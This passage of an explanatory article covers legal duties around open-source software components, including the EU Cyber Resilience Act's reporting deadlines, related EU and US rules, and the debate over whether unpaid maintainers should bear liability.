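US regulators have also held adopters responsible for open-source components. In 2017 attackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax through a known flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source web framework that Equifax had failed to update. The breach exposed the data of about 147 million people. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by the Federal Trade Commission and other authorities. The volunteers who maintain Struts had published a fix before the data theft and did not pay any of the settlement.

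### The rules in December 2026

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices on the EU market. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. These duties cover flaws in open-source components and apply to products that were already on sale.

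LiteLLM's October release shows how short these deadlines are. The company behind LiteLLM sells a paid edition, so the Act would probably treat the company as a manufacturer if it supplies the EU market. If it learned of the attack from the researcher's report at 12:06 UTC on 21 October, its early warning was due by 12:06 the next day, before it knew how the attacker had got in. The shop's own chatbot is probably outside the Act because customers use it only through a website, but a downloadable app that relied on the same server would be covered.

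From December 2027 manufacturers must also take due care in choosing components, including free ones, and keep an SBOM that lists at least the direct dependencies. If they find a flaw in a component, they must report it to its maintainer and share any fix they write. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

The Act doesn't cover open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, or people who only contribute code to someone else's project. Accepting donations without seeking a profit doesn't make a project commercial. Organisations, including some foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use are "stewards". They must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and meet some reporting duties, but the Act exempts them from fines.

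Two other EU laws affect the shop more directly. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a firm that discovers a leak of personal data must tell the regulator within 72 hours, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people concerned. The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer even if the defect was in a free component, but not from a volunteer who wrote that component outside any business.

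The EU AI Act deals with components mainly in high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. An ordinary shop chatbot is unlikely to be high-risk. The company that provides a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers of tools and components on the information and help they will give. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless they supply general-purpose AI models. Providers must also protect high-risk systems against attacks that tamper with pre-trained components. Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU institutions have since moved to postpone them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A provider should confirm which date applies to its system.

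The United States has no general equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act. For several years, federal agencies had to collect a form in which software suppliers confirmed that they followed secure development practices. The White House budget office withdrew that requirement in January 2026, and agencies now decide what evidence to ask for, which may include SBOMs. Other rules cover only certain products or companies. Since 2023, makers of new medical devices that can connect to the internet have had to give the Food and Drug Administration an SBOM that includes open-source parts. Companies listed on US stock markets must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors.

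### Should unpaid maintainers have legal duties?

Some people argue that maintainers should have duties because only they can protect the accounts that publish their packages. An adopter can do nothing about a stolen PyPI token until the bad release appears. Fixing a flaw once at its source also takes far less work than having thousands of companies find and patch it separately.

Maintainers reply that they gave their code away and promised nothing. The developer Thomas Depierre made this case in his 2022 essay *I am not a supplier*. A supplier has customers, who pay and can negotiate terms, while a volunteer may not know who uses the code. Volunteers also can't judge whether their code is safe in a product they have never seen. Legal duties could lead some of them to stop publishing. During the drafting of the Cyber Resilience Act, the Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit that runs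 PyPI, warned that the early text could make it liable for products containing Python code, even though it had earned nothing from that code. The exemptions in the final text address much of that concern.

More pressure on volunteers can also make the code less safe. A legal deadline would have given the accounts that pressed Lasse Collin to hand over XZ Utils another thing to complain about.

Even a modest security requirement can cause trouble. In 2022 PyPI began requiring two-factor login, which adds a second proof of identity to the password, for maintainers of its most downloaded packages. One of them, Markus Unterwaditzer, objected to doing unpaid work for companies' benefit and deleted his small file-writing package, atomicwrites, to escape the rule. Projects that needed its older versions broke until PyPI restored them. PyPI still extended the requirement to everyone who publishes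 there, and it now protects users against stolen passwords with little extra work for most maintainers.

This kind of login rule is easier to justify than legal liability, because it takes little effort to follow and covers something only the maintainer controls. Companies that sell open-source software have a much weaker claim to an exemption. LiteLLM had paid staff and a director of security, so its customers could reasonably expect it to revoke a leaked key.

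Adopters can also pass their duties on to volunteers informally. In January 2022, after the discovery of a serious flaw in the logging library Log4j, a large company emailed Daniel Stenberg a list of security questions about curl and asked for answers within 24 hours. It had no contract with Stenberg, who offered to reply once it bought support. Firms preparing for December 2027 may send many more such questionnaires. They would do better to answer what they can from the public code, pay for support when they need a maintainer's time, and send fixes along with their questions.
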